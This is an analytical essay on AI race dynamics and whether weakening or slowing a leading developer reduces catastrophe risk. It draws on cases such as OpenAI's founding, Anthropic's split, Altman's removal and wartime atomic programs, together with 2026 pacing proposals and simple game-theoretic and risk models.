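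OpenAI launched as a nonprofit in December 2015. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless next to Google's spending. He ended up giving under $45 million, and other donors gave a little over $90 million in total, according to an OpenAI post quoted by Fortune (2024).

At first OpenAI probably did Google more good than harm. On launch day Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits, and OpenAI raised its founding team's salaries by $100,000 each. That may have made researchers more expensive for Google too. But OpenAI also published much of its research, and in July 2017 Sutskever reported that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's algorithms. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher who had moved to Tesla, warned Musk in January 2018 that if OpenAI couldn't seriously compete and kept publishing, it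 might be making things worse by giving Google free ideas to use at a larger scale.

Musk had by then concluded that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He thought only Tesla, his car company, offered any hope, and that even then the chance of becoming a counterweight to Google was small. He left OpenAI's board that February. He had badly misjudged OpenAI's position. It released GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in 2022, and by 2023 it had become the leader.

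The founders' view of Google is harder to judge. After GPT-3 came out, Google's head of AI research urged the company to pool its computing power and train one giant model. Its leaders didn't agree until ChatGPT threatened their business. Google therefore scaled up its models more slowly than a company that cared only about winning would have, although it may have been protecting its reputation and its search engine rather than the world. In the 2026 AI Safety Index, OpenAI scores only slightly higher than Google DeepMind. Nobody can check how Google would have behaved if no serious rival had appeared.

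In September 2017, while OpenAI's founders were negotiating a for-profit structure, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that the structure would give him a path to absolute control over AGI. They thought it made no sense to found OpenAI to prevent a dictatorship and then give one person the chance to become a dictator. Musk replied that he had had enough, and stopped the discussions.

### The founders of Anthropic leave OpenAI

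By late 2020 OpenAI had the most impressive language model, and Dario Amodei had done a great deal to give it that lead. He had pushed to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new supercomputer, when researchers called a few dozen chips large-scale. Some colleagues wanted to go more gradually. In an early version of the plan to use a lead for safety work, Amodei wanted to build the model quickly but not release it straight away, so that OpenAI would have time to make it safe before others caught up.

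OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020. After a dispute with the company's executives, Amodei and several senior colleagues left and founded Anthropic in 2021, saying they wanted to put safety first. In effect, they did not trust OpenAI's leadership to do so.

Losing the people who had led the work on GPT-3 must have hurt OpenAI somewhat, but it launched ChatGPT less than two years after they left. Anthropic had a working chatbot in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid speeding up the race. ChatGPT came out that November and sped up the race anyway. Anthropic's restraint delayed that by a few months at most, and it gave OpenAI the advantage of being first.

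OpenAI kept the lead until early 2024, and Anthropic has often held it since. Anthropic's founders added a competitor when they left OpenAI, but their departure did not visibly slow OpenAI.

Some evidence supports Anthropic's founders. Their company has better safety grades than OpenAI, which has since moved away from its original nonprofit structure. But the difference in grades is small, and Anthropic has dropped its unconditional promise to pause. Critics add that the founders did more to speed up AI while at OpenAI than they have since done to make it safe. Their work on GPT-3 drew other companies' researchers towards large language models, although most executives held back until ChatGPT came out. The usual defence is that somebody else would soon have built such models. Google's slowness is evidence against this, at least for the first few years.

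### OpenAI's board removes Sam Altman

When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, the company had a larger lead than any developer has had since. It had released GPT-4 eight months earlier, and no competitor had yet released a better model.

The directors said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. One of them, Helen Toner, later said that he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Her complaint was about caution, or at least about whether anyone could check it. But a law firm that reviewed the dismissal for the next board attributed it to a breakdown in trust and said that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused it.

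In theory, the board had a stronger tool against a leading AI developer than anyone else has had. Altman had proposed a similar one in a November 2015 email, which OpenAI has published. He suggested bylaws that would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity.

In practice the directors' power lasted five days. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, also signed it. The directors approached Anthropic about a merger, but the companies did not merge. Altman returned, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

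OpenAI kept its lead and lost almost no time after its board fired Sam Altman in November 2023. If the board had refused to reinstate him, AI development might have been no slower, because most of the staff would have moved to Microsoft, which had the chips they needed and no nonprofit board above it. A challenge can destroy a leading company and leave its capabilities nearly intact somewhere with weaker oversight.

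Whether the directors were right about Altman remains disputed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the trial of Musk's lawsuit that year revealed more about the removal, through evidence that included emails, diary entries and text messages. But the trial was about OpenAI's change of structure, so the jury did not have to decide whether Altman had misled the board. The directors said very little in public at the time, so employees had to choose between a chief executive they knew and an accusation without details. This probably made Altman's reinstatement more likely.

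### Elon Musk founds xAI

OpenAI was still the leader when Musk founded xAI in 2023. He believed that OpenAI had abandoned its founding purpose for profit. In March of that year, he registered xAI and signed an open letter asking all developers to stop training models stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months.

Musk's reasoning had changed little since 2018. The Daily Dot quotes OpenAI's account that he left because he thought Google needed a relevant competitor. Now he was building xAI to compete with OpenAI. xAI bought enormous numbers of chips and hired researchers from the other leading companies, which may have raised OpenAI's costs but did not visibly slow its research. After GPT-4, Anthropic and Google took the lead from OpenAI, and xAI had no model in the top three in late 2026.

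The available evidence suggests that xAI is less careful than OpenAI, though Musk may have expected the opposite. xAI has much worse safety grades, and its safeguards failed FAR.AI's tests, while OpenAI's withstood them.

The courts have not settled whether Musk was right about OpenAI. The jury in his lawsuit took two hours to find that he had sued too late, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported, and the judge dismissed his claims on that ground. OpenAI's lawyer had pointed out that Musk sued only after founding his own AI company, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. Someone can be sincerely worried about a leader and also stand to profit from its downfall, and outsiders have great difficulty separating the two motives.

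### Heavy water and the German bomb

Germany seemed to have a head start on the atomic bomb. A German chemist had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the German war office started a secret project within months. The Allies took it for granted that Hitler would use a bomb if he had one, so they did not need to estimate how cautious Germany would be. But they did not know how far along the Germans were, as the author Neal Bascomb told National Geographic (2016).

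The Allies knew that the Germans were using heavy water from the Vemork plant in Norway. Heavy water slows neutrons, which lets a reactor run on natural uranium and produce plutonium for bombs. On 27 February 1943, nine Norwegian commandos broke into the plant to wreck its production equipment, according to the Nuclear Museum. American bombers attacked the plant that November, and in February 1944 saboteurs sank a ferry carrying heavy water towards Germany.

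The United States built the atomic bomb first, but historians disagree about how much the sabotage of Germany's heavy water supply in Norway contributed to that. Scientific American's *Operation Gunnerside* argues that the resulting months of delay may well have prevented a German victory. Kurt Diebner, an administrator of the German project, said after the war that the loss of Norwegian heavy water was the main reason the project never had a working reactor.

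Other evidence suggests that the project would have failed anyway. Physics World calls the effect of the sabotage rather limited, since the German project was also short of money and divided by internal disputes. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022) also describes two scientific mistakes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*. German researchers measured the properties of graphite wrongly and so ruled it out as an alternative to heavy water, which was much scarcer. They also arranged the uranium in their reactors inefficiently until February 1945.

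Even with a working reactor, Germany would still have been far from building a bomb. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) estimates that such reactors make about three-quarters of a gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of power. The Nagasaki bomb used about 6.3 kilograms, which a one-megawatt experimental reactor would have needed 23 years to produce. The Americans used three reactors of 250 megawatts each.

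Popp and colleagues conclude that Germany never started a bomb programme. Its uranium project cost about 10 million marks, half a per cent of what Germany spent on the V-2 rocket. By June 1942, eight months before the raid, the munitions minister, Albert Speer, had decided that pursuing a bomb was futile. The historian Mark Walker, in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, thinks the scientists did try, in the sense that they got as far as they could with what they had. Popp and colleagues dispute this, but both sides agree that the German state never made the industrial effort a bomb required.

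The Allies were right about how Hitler would have used a bomb, but they overestimated how close he was to having one. The raid was still a sensible gamble because it required few resources and a German bomb could have done enormous harm. It also carried little risk of making Germany more hostile, because the two sides were already fighting a total war. Sabotaging an AI developer in peacetime could make the developer more hostile.

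The Allies' mistake about the German bomb project also had much larger consequences. Walker finds it hard to imagine the United States spending so much on the bomb without credible reports of a German project, or the Soviet Union making a comparable effort without the American one. If Walker is right, fear of a supposed leader that was barely competing helped to start the nuclear arms race. Ord finds it surprising that the Allies spied so little on the German project when they went to such lengths to sabotage it. Better intelligence in 1942 might have shown them that they were ahead, but they might well have carried on regardless, since almost everyone on the American project kept working after it became clear in 1944 that Germany had no bomb.

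### The atomic spies

The United States clearly led in developing the atomic bomb by 1944, when Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, contacted a Soviet agent. Hall said half a century later that he had been "worried about the dangers of an American monopoly of atomic weapons", particularly if a depression followed the war (*Suspected Spy Tells Story After 50 Years*, Spokesman-Review).

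The historian Alex Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, is somewhat wary of this explanation, because it was easier to give in the 1990s than in 1944. He suspects that ego played a part. But Hall gave a similar reason at the time, according to a former KGB officer's notes from the Soviet archives, quoted in *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*. He wanted to make sure that nobody could blackmail the Soviet Union at the peace conference. His distrust of the leader came with a great deal of misplaced faith in the runner-up. He said that the Soviet Union was the only country that "could be trusted with such a terrible thing", a claim he left out of the later statement.

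Klaus Fuchs, a more senior physicist, was a communist refugee from Nazi Germany who spied mainly out of political loyalty. In his 1950 confession, he said he had lost faith in some of his old beliefs and had stopped passing on secrets. After his release from prison, he told Soviet agents the opposite. Even if he had changed his mind, he couldn't take back the secrets he had already given them.

Both men gave the Soviets the design of the plutonium bomb. Getting it from two sources reassured Soviet scientists that it wasn't a trick, and they copied it for their first test, on 29 August 1949, which ended a four-year American monopoly. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes how American scientists, generals and politicians failed to predict when the monopoly would end.

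Estimates of the time the spies saved vary a good deal:

- David Holloway, who wrote a standard history of the Soviet programme, thinks the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without them, which implies a gain of two to three years.
- Ord gives one to two years as the common estimate.
- Gordin doubts that they saved any time, because Soviet scientists checked everything so laboriously, but accepts that they removed a lot of uncertainty.

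Wellerstein thinks the saving is very hard to measure, partly because most of the work was producing the plutonium and uranium, which the Soviets largely had to work out for themselves. They also benefited from uranium captured in Germany, which, according to the head of their programme, brought forward their first plutonium reactor by about a year, and from a detailed report that the American government published on its own project in August 1945. Hiroshima also helped by proving that a bomb was possible, and Stalin greatly expanded the Soviet effort afterwards.

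The United States stayed ahead after 1949 but sped up its nuclear weapons work. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, and four days later President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue. Truman might well have done so anyway after the Soviet test. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), it is unclear how much the confession affected that order, but the Fuchs case definitely influenced a second one. The Americans tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviets tested a weapon that used fusion in 1953. Helping the Soviet Union catch up therefore led to a closer race for a more powerful weapon.

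Hall thought an American monopoly on the atomic bomb was dangerous, and later suggested that the United States might have bombed China in 1949 or the early 1950s if the monopoly had lasted. That is possible, since it had already dropped two atomic bombs on Japan. But *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that the Soviet bomb also made Stalin more willing to support North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950, because he thought it would deter the Americans from intervening. If so, a longer monopoly might have delayed or prevented the Korean War. Both arguments rest on guesses about what leaders would have done, and the outcome might have depended on luck in either case.

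Spying also damaged trust. The exposure of another spy, Alan Nunn May, in 1946 may have reduced the chance of placing atomic weapons under international control. The physicist Niels Bohr had proposed trying to avoid an arms race by openly telling the Soviets about the bomb before anyone used it, but Churchill rejected the idea. Ord points out that the Allies would have lost little by telling them, because the Soviets already knew, but he isn't sure it would have prevented the Cold War.

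Ord draws a lesson for AI from how quickly secrets leaked from the American and British projects. Despite wartime security, key ideas got out roughly two months to two years after each breakthrough. A developer that plans to get ahead first and work on safety later may find that it has hardly any lead left by then, even if nobody tries to weaken it.

### Japan's memory chips

In the mid-1980s Japanese companies such as NEC, Toshiba and Hitachi dominated the market for memory chips. Their American competitors complained that the Japanese sold chips abroad below cost and kept foreign chips out of Japan, but did not accuse them of carelessness. Economists disputed the charge of selling below cost, because chip makers everywhere tend to sell below their average cost when demand is weak.

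In a 1986 agreement with the United States, Japan promised to stop the cheap exports, and a side letter set out an expectation that foreign companies would win 20% of the Japanese market within five years. The American government decided that Japan wasn't keeping its word and imposed tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods in 1987.

The agreement at first enriched the Japanese producers it was aimed at. They cut output, prices rose, and in 1988 they made very large profits. American producers gained less from the higher prices than they might have, because most, including Intel, had already left the memory business. American computer makers had to pay more for chips.

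Samsung, a South Korean company that had been losing money on memory chips since it entered the market in 1983, could now sell them at a profit. It kept investing while others hesitated, and by 1993 it was the world's largest producer of memory chips. After the agreement, the lead in memory had passed from Japan to South Korea instead of returning to the United States.

The agreement probably helped Samsung through its most difficult years, but it may not have been the main cause of Samsung's rise. The yen roughly doubled in value against the dollar between 1985 and 1988, which would have hurt Japanese exporters even without the agreement. Samsung had also licensed a chip design from the American company Micron and was willing to build factories during a slump. Personal computers, meanwhile, created demand for cheap chips, whereas Japanese companies had specialised in very durable ones for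 mainframes.

The case shows how easily the parties to a dispute can overlook a third company. In 1986 American negotiators were thinking about Japan, much as someone comparing Anthropic with OpenAI today might forget about Google. Nothing in the case corresponds to caution, so it can't show whether challenging a leader makes a technology safer.

### How much a few cases can show

The challengers often misjudged the leader's position. The Allies overestimated Germany, American officials underestimated the Soviet Union, and Musk thought Google was out of reach. Because the errors went in both directions, an outsider can't correct for them simply by assuming that the real lead is shorter than it looks. These errors are a reason to be less confident in any estimate of a lead, and especially in a plan that works only if the lead is a particular length.

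None of the four challenges in AI visibly slowed the leader, and three of them added a competitor. They are weaker evidence than four independent cases would be, because they are closely connected. Altman and Musk co-founded OpenAI, Anthropic's founders left it, OpenAI's board tried to remove Altman, and Musk founded xAI to compete with it. The same few people made many of the decisions, and the same investment boom allowed every new company to raise money. A challenge to the leader could turn out very differently in a field where capital was scarce.

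The two atomic cases are also connected, because fear of Germany drove the project that Hall and Fuchs then betrayed. All seven cases are famous, partly because something dramatic followed. Historians would write less about a leader that quietly slowed down under pressure, with no crisis afterwards.

In 1956 the American government made the telephone monopoly AT&T license its existing patents to other American companies free of charge, and many of them built successful products on its inventions. Economists usually count that as a success for competition policy. But someone who fears an AI catastrophe would have to judge it differently, because it helped more companies develop the technology faster.

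The largest gap in the evidence is that nobody knows what would have happened without the challenge. If OpenAI had never existed, Google, which had invented the transformer, might have built something like ChatGPT a year later, or it might have kept its models in the laboratory for much longer. OpenAI's founding made little difference to the pace of AI if the delay would have been only a year, but it may have left the world with several fewer years to prepare if Google would have held back for longer. The founders' emails record what they feared and intended, but they aren't enough to determine what Google would have done without OpenAI.

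## Would slowing every developer work better than slowing one?

Delaying every developer avoids the main drawback of weakening only the leader. In the earlier example, the leader would finish in month 12 and the runner-up in month 15, so setting back the leader alone by five months gained the world only three. If both lose five months, the world gains all five, and the leader keeps its three-month lead, which it can use for safety work. The result is similar in the 2013 race model. With capabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 and maximum enmity, lowering the leader's capability by 0.3 raised the risk from 50% to 80%, while lowering both developers' capabilities by 0.3 leaves it at 50%.

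That holds for a delay of fixed length, but other ways of slowing everyone do change the leads. If every developer worked at half speed, the two would finish in months 24 and 30, and the lead would double. A ceiling on capability shrinks the lead, because the leader must stop there while the others catch up. When the ceiling lifts, they all start from the same point, which is the most dangerous position in the 2013 model.

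Delaying every developer equally also keeps a careless leader in first place. People who mainly fear the leader's power have less reason to favor an equal delay than people who can't tell which developer is more careful.

### The calls for a slower pace

In late July 2026, employees of the leading developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures and the backing of both OpenAI and Anthropic by the time Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reprinted it. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask for a pause.

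The cautious wording let people sign even if they disagreed about how much to slow down, but it left open the hard question of what slowing down would mean in practice. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that "no one knows what that means", so opponents attack plans nobody has made and supporters promise benefits that might never arrive.

Amodei's September essay got a quick response. Within nine hours the four biggest developers had endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. On 30 November Amodei followed it with the outline of a law, which Parekh says would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. They would have to:

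- assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally
- let the government or licensed outsiders test their models
- give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have
- wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.

The government could block a release, or even training, if it judged the risk unacceptable. An agency could lengthen the wait, and states could pass stricter laws. Amodei still rejects a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable".

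VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, list statements of support made at about the same time. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control, and Microsoft's head of AI said there was no way forward without regulation. None of these statements, as VandeHei and Allen report them, endorses the 60-to-90-day wait. They also found no new laws and no real enforcement in the 11 weeks since Amodei's first essay. President Trump has warned that tighter safety rules could help China, according to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War*.

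### How much time the measures would buy

The AI Futures Project has estimated the effects of several of these measures. The first three rows come from *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), and the last comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026).

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
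| A 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| A 60-to-90-day wait | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months to the same two points |
| A 15% cap on the share of computing power that goes to making AI more capable | About a year to the "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves itself |

The figure in the first row is surprisingly low, given that the training delay is Anthropic's largest recent sacrifice. But a company that postpones one run continues its research and can start the run later with better methods. Lifland thinks the figure is slightly too low. Even so, the delay seems more useful as evidence that Anthropic is willing to make sacrifices than as a way to gain time.

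All four figures are rough, and they come from a group that wants a far longer slowdown. The third row also assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds Anthropic's voluntary 14 days absurdly short. He had earlier compared the company to a driver near a canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 km/h to 50. He now thinks slowing to 85 would have been a fairer comparison.

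### Would a fixed wait fall hardest on the leader?

Suppose the leader finishes a new model on day 0, the runner-up finishes an equally capable one on day 30, and the law requires a 60-day wait. The wait's effect on the 30-day lead depends on what "significantly greater" is measured against.

If a law requires developers to wait 60 days before using a model that is a large enough advance, its effect on a 30-day lead depends on what regulators compare the model with. If they compare it with the same developer's previous model, both companies have to wait. The leader can use its model on day 60 and the runner-up on day 90, so the lead is still 30 days. If they compare it with the best model from any developer, only the leader has to wait, and the runner-up can use its model on day 30, a month before the leader. A third version would hold back every model as capable as the leader's until 60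 days after the first one appeared, so both companies could start on the same day.

Amodei's wording doesn't make clear which of these he means. Anthropic's own 14-day rule covers each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". If a law used that wording, a company that was only catching up might never have to wait. Lawmakers could avoid the problem by comparing each developer's new models with its own earlier ones.

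Another gap opens if the leader sells its new model during the wait. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) distinguishes a wait that binds only the developer's own researchers from one that also covers outside users. If only the developer's researchers had to wait, rivals could buy access and use the model in their research before the leader could. Amodei's wording seems to cover everyone, but that rule would be hard to enforce against customers.

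The best-known criticism of the plan is that it would help the leader too much. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an industry shapes for its own benefit. He argued that testing and assessment are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", while the many firms that customise small models cannot. If the law covers only companies at or near the frontier, most of those firms would escape it, but a new company would still face the full cost just as it became a serious competitor. In most of the race models, fewer competitors means less danger, so someone who fears loss of control might accept that barrier, though someone who fears concentrated power should be more worried by it.

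Karpf notes that the call to slow down comes from Anthropic, the company that is winning. An equal delay for every developer would preserve Anthropic's lead, so its support for a delay is weak evidence of caution. Self-interest explains OpenAI's support slightly less well, because the same delay would keep OpenAI in second place.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, fears a different kind of capture. Part of Amodei's plan would require a company to show that a model was safe before it could continue. Nobody yet knows how to show this for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so examiners would have to rely on judgement while under pressure to approve models. Companies could then carry on as before with official approval. Westover's colleagues prefer limits on computing power, which an auditor can measure.

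### Enforcement at home and abroad

The companies can't simply agree among themselves to slow down, because a pact between competitors to delay their products could look like a cartel. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of antitrust action may deter even cooperation that is clearly beneficial. Amodei also thinks some forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons.

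A law would remove that obstacle, but someone would have to check that companies obeyed it. A company could keep its newest model out of its official research programme and run it on chips that no inspector monitors. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) therefore argues that even a simple wait requires companies to report how they use all their computing power and independent auditors to check those reports. Evaluators inside the companies could help, but no such system exists yet.

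Developers abroad are a harder problem. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would provide time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". If all the American companies slow down equally, none loses its commercial advantage over the others. But an American law on its own would use up part of the country's lead, which is a drawback if the extra time would be worth more later.

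According to Parekh, Amodei puts that lead at six to 12 months at most. A 60-to-90-day wait might delay development by five months, which is shorter than the lead. A cap on computing power that caused a year's delay would use up the lead unless Chinese developers slowed down as well. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect Chinese developers to slow somewhat, because they would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. The evidence on how heavily Chinese developers rely on copying is poor.

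### An international halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods, and has drafted a treaty to prevent this. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would halt progress towards superintelligence until developers could build it safely, which might take decades.

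The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs above 10²² would need approval and monitoring. The ban would cover new models on the scale of DeepSeek's R1, which was released in January 2025 and took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The coalition would also restrict research into methods that let developers do more with the same computing power. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies would look for hidden chips by tracking supply chains and electricity use, and with the help of whistleblowers.

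Scher and colleagues list the drawbacks of their proposed agreement. The world would forgo useful AI, and the United States would give up its technological lead. Inspections could leak sensitive information, and industry and financial markets would suffer. The agreement would also open some routes to authoritarian power, though they think fewer than the present course does. They concede that the political will for it doesn't exist. The United States would lose its lead because a long halt limits how far any developer can advance, while those behind can catch up to that limit. If the agreement collapsed, the race would restart with the main rivals almost level.

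The treaty would gain less time if some countries refused to sign. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Under a pact between the United States and China, it would probably take a couple of years for someone else to catch up. They propose offering other countries security and access to AI infrastructure, and imposing sanctions on those that still refuse.

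Chips are a source of leverage because few companies can make them. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* also makes this point, but it is fairly pessimistic about domestic regulation and more so about international restraint.

Lifland thinks the United States should pause first, to show China it is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing the race. This plan depends on China treating the pause as an invitation to negotiate rather than a chance to gain ground.

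### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Axios called the companies' position a classic prisoner's dilemma. If so, no company will keep a promise to slow down unless someone can punish it for breaking the promise. Some writers on AI safety reject the comparison, because the winner of this race might die with everyone else.

Suppose two developers each value winning at 10, both stopping at 0, losing at −10 and a catastrophe at −90. If both build, each has an even chance of winning, and only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. The table shows the expected value for a developer at two levels of risk.

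| | 5% risk of catastrophe | 20% risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 0 | 0 |
| It builds and its rival stops | 5 | −10 |
| Both build | −4.5 | −18 |
| It stops and its rival builds | −14 | −26 |

At a 5% risk of catastrophe, building is better whatever the rival does, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, a developer that expects its rival to stop would rather stop too. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a rabbit if they doubt the other. The race becomes a stag hunt when the risk exceeds *W*/(*W* + *C*), where *W* is the value of winning and *C* is the harm from a catastrophe. Here *C* is nine times *W*, so the threshold is 10%. It would be 1% for someone who thought a catastrophe 99 times as bad as winning is good, and 50% for someone who thought them equal.

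The algebra is right, but a developer that stops still has to trust its rival to stop too. If the risk is 20%, a developer should stop only if it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to stop. If the risk is 12%, that threshold rises to 81%. Having more rivals makes this harder. If two rivals are each 80% likely to stop, independently, the chance that both do is only 64%.

The model also assumes that everyone's AI is equally dangerous. If a company puts the risk from its own AI at 5% and the risk from its rival's at 20%, building alone is worth 5 to it, and it will want to continue even if its rival stops. This fits Zarkesh's description of Anthropic. A company's confidence in its own caution can therefore bring back the prisoner's dilemma.

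Restraint also becomes easier if we assume that the loser's AI could be dangerous too, which is possible because the top companies are so close together. If each system independently has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk when both build is 36%, and each developer's expected payoff is about −32. The payoff for stopping alone is −26, so a developer should stop even if its rival won't. Since the companies haven't stopped, their leaders presumably think the risk is lower, trust their own precautions more, or value winning more.

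The companies' calls for regulation don't show which game they are in. In both games, each developer would rather everyone stopped than everyone raced, so it would welcome a law. A better test would be whether a company stopped once it could see that its rivals had stopped. In the meantime, a law with both inspections and penalties would work in either game.

### One developer slows down first

If the race is a stag hunt, a believable promise from one developer could change what the others do. In Gan's model, one company's large cut in capability research leads its rivals to cut theirs too.

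One such promise has already worked. In September, Anthropic committed itself to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman replied the same day that OpenAI "will do the same", in a post that Reece (2026), in *Pacing the frontier*, quotes, and OpenAI named its evaluators two months later. But giving evaluators access costs a company little time. Anthropic's 14-day wait and training delay are a harder test, and none of the replies that VandeHei and Allen describe included a matching delay. (They were writing only two days after the announcement.)

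A developer's promise to slow down will only slow its rivals if they can check it and believe it will last, and if the developer is close enough behind or ahead of them for its speed to matter. The rivals must also be rushing because they fear being overtaken. If they mainly want to be first, they will use the promise as a chance to get ahead. Anthropic calls its steps experiments rather than permanent commitments, which makes them easier to abandon and so less likely to persuade rivals.

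A company could reduce its own risk by promising to wait 60 days if every close rival accepted the same wait and the same inspectors. It would give up nothing unless the others joined. This promise would be more specific than the companies' existing offers to pause and wouldn't depend on China.

### A trailing developer pauses

A trailing developer could also relieve the pressure on the leader by stopping. This would lengthen the leader's lead, whereas weakening the leader would shorten it. A leader that no longer fears being overtaken can take its time and be more careful, so a developer that can't win might as well stop.

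The trailing developer has to believe that it can't win, prefer the leader's safe victory to a catastrophe, and have little to gain from finishing second. The leader has to be able to see that the pause is real, be confident of staying ahead if its rival starts again, and think that more time would make its AI safer.

OpenAI and Google are too close to the leader to lose hope of winning, and second place is too profitable to give up. A company far behind might accept that it can't win, but its pause would hardly affect the leader.

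One company's pause may not be enough if another company is close behind. In the 2013 model, if three companies have capabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.75 and the second pauses, the leader's margin grows from 0.1 to 0.15, and the risk falls only from 90% to 85%. If the third company's capability were 0.4 instead, the risk would fall to 50%.

A Chinese pause could reduce the competitive pressure on the leader more than a pause by any single company, since it would remove the main objection to an American slowdown. China's developers are far enough behind that its government might doubt they can win. But to pause, it would have to trust an American winner to treat China well, and give up AI that would be valuable even if it were second-best. American limits on chip sales make it safer for American companies to slow down, because China would need longer to catch up if it restarted, but they also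 give China less reason to trust an American winner.

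## How should someone decide when neither developer's caution is known?

Most ways of slowing every developer require a law or a treaty, so a donor, an employee or a government agency may be able to affect only one company. They have to decide whether to weaken it without knowing how careful it is or how careful its replacement would be. They can still calculate how suspicious of the leader they would need to be before weakening it makes sense.

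### A worked example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose the leader is cautious with probability *q*. If the leader wins, the *conditional risk*, meaning the probability of catastrophe given that this developer wins, is:

- 10% if it is cautious and still has its lead
- 20% if it is cautious but has lost its lead
- 40% if it is incautious, with or without a lead.

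If the runner-up wins, the conditional risk is *x*%. The leader has a 70% chance of winning if everyone leaves it alone. Weakening it cuts that chance to 50% and destroys its lead. The total risk, in percentage points, is then:

- Leaving the leader alone: 0.7 × [10*q* + 40(1 − *q*)] + 0.3*x* = 28 − 21*q* + 0.3*x*
- Weakening it: 0.5 × [20*q* + 40(1 − *q*)] + 0.5*x* = 20 − 10*q* + 0.5*x*

Weakening gives the lower total only if 11*q* is less than 8 − 0.2*x*, or

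*q* < (8 − 0.2*x*)/11.

Weakening the leader may also delay the first dangerous system. If the extra time lowers the risk by 2 percentage points in every case, the 8 in the formula becomes a 10. Weakening the leader stops helping once the leader is likely enough to be cautious, and the table shows that threshold.

| Risk if the runner-up wins | Weakening helps if *q* is below | The same, if the delay is worth 2 points |
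|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| 30% | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| 40% | Never | 0.18 |

The thresholds are low because weakening a cautious leader adds more risk than weakening an incautious one removes. When *x* is 30, weakening a cautious leader raises the total risk from 16% to 25%, while weakening an incautious one lowers it only from 37% to 35%. Someone therefore needs to be fairly sure that the leader is incautious before weakening it.

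Weakening the leader can raise the total risk even when the runner-up is the safer of the two. If *q* is 0.5 and *x* is 20, the leader's conditional risk averages 25%, which is worse than the runner-up's. Weakening the leader still raises the total risk from 23.5% to 25%, because the weakened leader wins half the time and, if it is cautious, no longer has a lead it can use to reduce risk.

The result depends heavily on whether the lead is long enough for a useful pause. If the leader is only two or three weeks ahead, as in late 2026, it may not be. A cautious leader's risk would then be 20% whether or not anyone weakened it, and with *x* at 30, the threshold would rise from 0.18 to 0.5. So people who agree about the leader's character can disagree about weakening it because they disagree about the length of its lead.

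### When the runner-up is just as hard to judge

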